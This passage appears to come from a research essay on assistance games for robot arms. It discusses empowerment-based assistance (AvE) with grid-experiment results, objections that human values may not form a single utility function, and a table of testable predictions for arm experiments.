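Because goals are hard to infer, *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant skip inferring them and instead increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state. When every action has a predictable result, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in a given number of steps.

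Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. Each result comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, true one included | 100%, 2.6 steps | 100%, 4.4 steps |
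| Two candidate goals, true one missing | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.5 steps |
| Every cell a candidate goal | 50%, 2.3 steps | 90%, 4.4 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.2 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.9 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there. The empowerment assistant would have moved it. The failures are partly due to an operator model that ignores waiting. A goal-inferring assistant could instead learn from waiting that a person who stops beside a block probably wants what is under it.

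Du and colleagues ran a user study with a simulated moon lander. Instead of computing empowerment, they used a faster measure of how widely the craft's final states vary after random sequences of actions. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and people succeeded more often, but it could not beat an assistant that knew the landing site.

Empowerment would give an arm little reason to approach the cups. If the gripper carries out every push, an operator in open space can reach six cells in two steps from either (0, 0) or (0, 1). Empowerment is log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits in both places, so stepping forward does not increase it. In a gap one cell wide, the operator can reach only three cells, and empowerment falls to 1.6 bits. The robot would therefore help the operator out of tight spaces and perhaps away from joint limits, but leave the whole approach to the operator.

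This suits an operator whose goal is not on the list. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. An arm could plan over its listed goals while one of them explains the operator's inputs well, and otherwise keep the operator's options open instead of handing back control.

### What cups leave out

Human values may have none of the three properties that make a cup a simple goal: the operator knows which cup they want, the choice stays the same throughout the movement, and anyone can see afterwards whether the robot got it right.

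*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume the person has a utility function for the machine to estimate. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no single function ranks every outcome, and *θ* has no true value to find. Uncertainty about *θ* does not solve this, because every candidate also assumes a single ranking. The paper also objects that inferring what people should get from what they do turns a description into a norm.

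People may also not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly between options whose rewards the person is still discovering. Inference that treats each choice as a noisy sign of a settled preference can fail, because the person may make an early choice only to try an option.

The Minecraft study does not resolve these objections. Although it has 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, each one is definite, and participants had a complete and fixed goal because they could display the finished house as a transparent blueprint.

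The objections limit what a successful arm experiment can show. An assistance method that works with cups may still fail when the robot has to infer a person's values. But if it fails with cups, where the person has a clear goal and the robot has a short list of possible goals, there is little reason to expect it to work without either. Arm experiments are therefore more useful for finding faults in the theory than for confirming it. They could move a little closer to the hard case by, for example, letting people taste several foods while the robot feeds them, so that their preferences form during the trial.

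### Predictions an arm study could refute

Experiments can refute claims about how people behave in an assistance game and about which robots help them most, but they cannot refute the game itself, because it is a definition.

| Prediction | Test on an arm | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People teach a robot that is trying to infer their goal | Compare early pushes with assistance on and off | Equally informative pushes in both conditions |
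| Modelling teaching improves goal inference | Fit both kinds of operator model to assisted trials with stated goals | The teaching model gives the true goals no more probability |
| A robot that keeps some doubt stays open to correction | Give the wrong cup a high prior probability | People push correctly but often end up at the wrong cup |
| Questions should depend on whether the answer changes the next action | Compare this rule with asking whenever the belief is uncertain | Asking more often saves time without extra annoyance |
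| Empowerment helps when the true goal is not on the list | Compare it with giving the operator full control | No saving in time or effort |

In the first test, the two cups should need different wrist angles, so that the robot can start rotating as soon as it identifies the goal. With two identical cups straight ahead, the robot would move forward whatever its belief about the goal, and early teaching would gain the operator very little. Participants also need enough practice to discover that an early sideways push brings the right rotation sooner.

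On the grid at *β* = 1, an operator who isn't teaching makes the first push toward the wanted cup 47% of the time, while one who is teaching should do so nearly every time. Among 20 operators, that is about 9 versus nearly 20, a difference even a small study could detect. If practised operators don't push sideways more often when the robot is helping, a fixed operator model loses little by leaving out teaching, and the simpler POMDP is the better choice for an arm.
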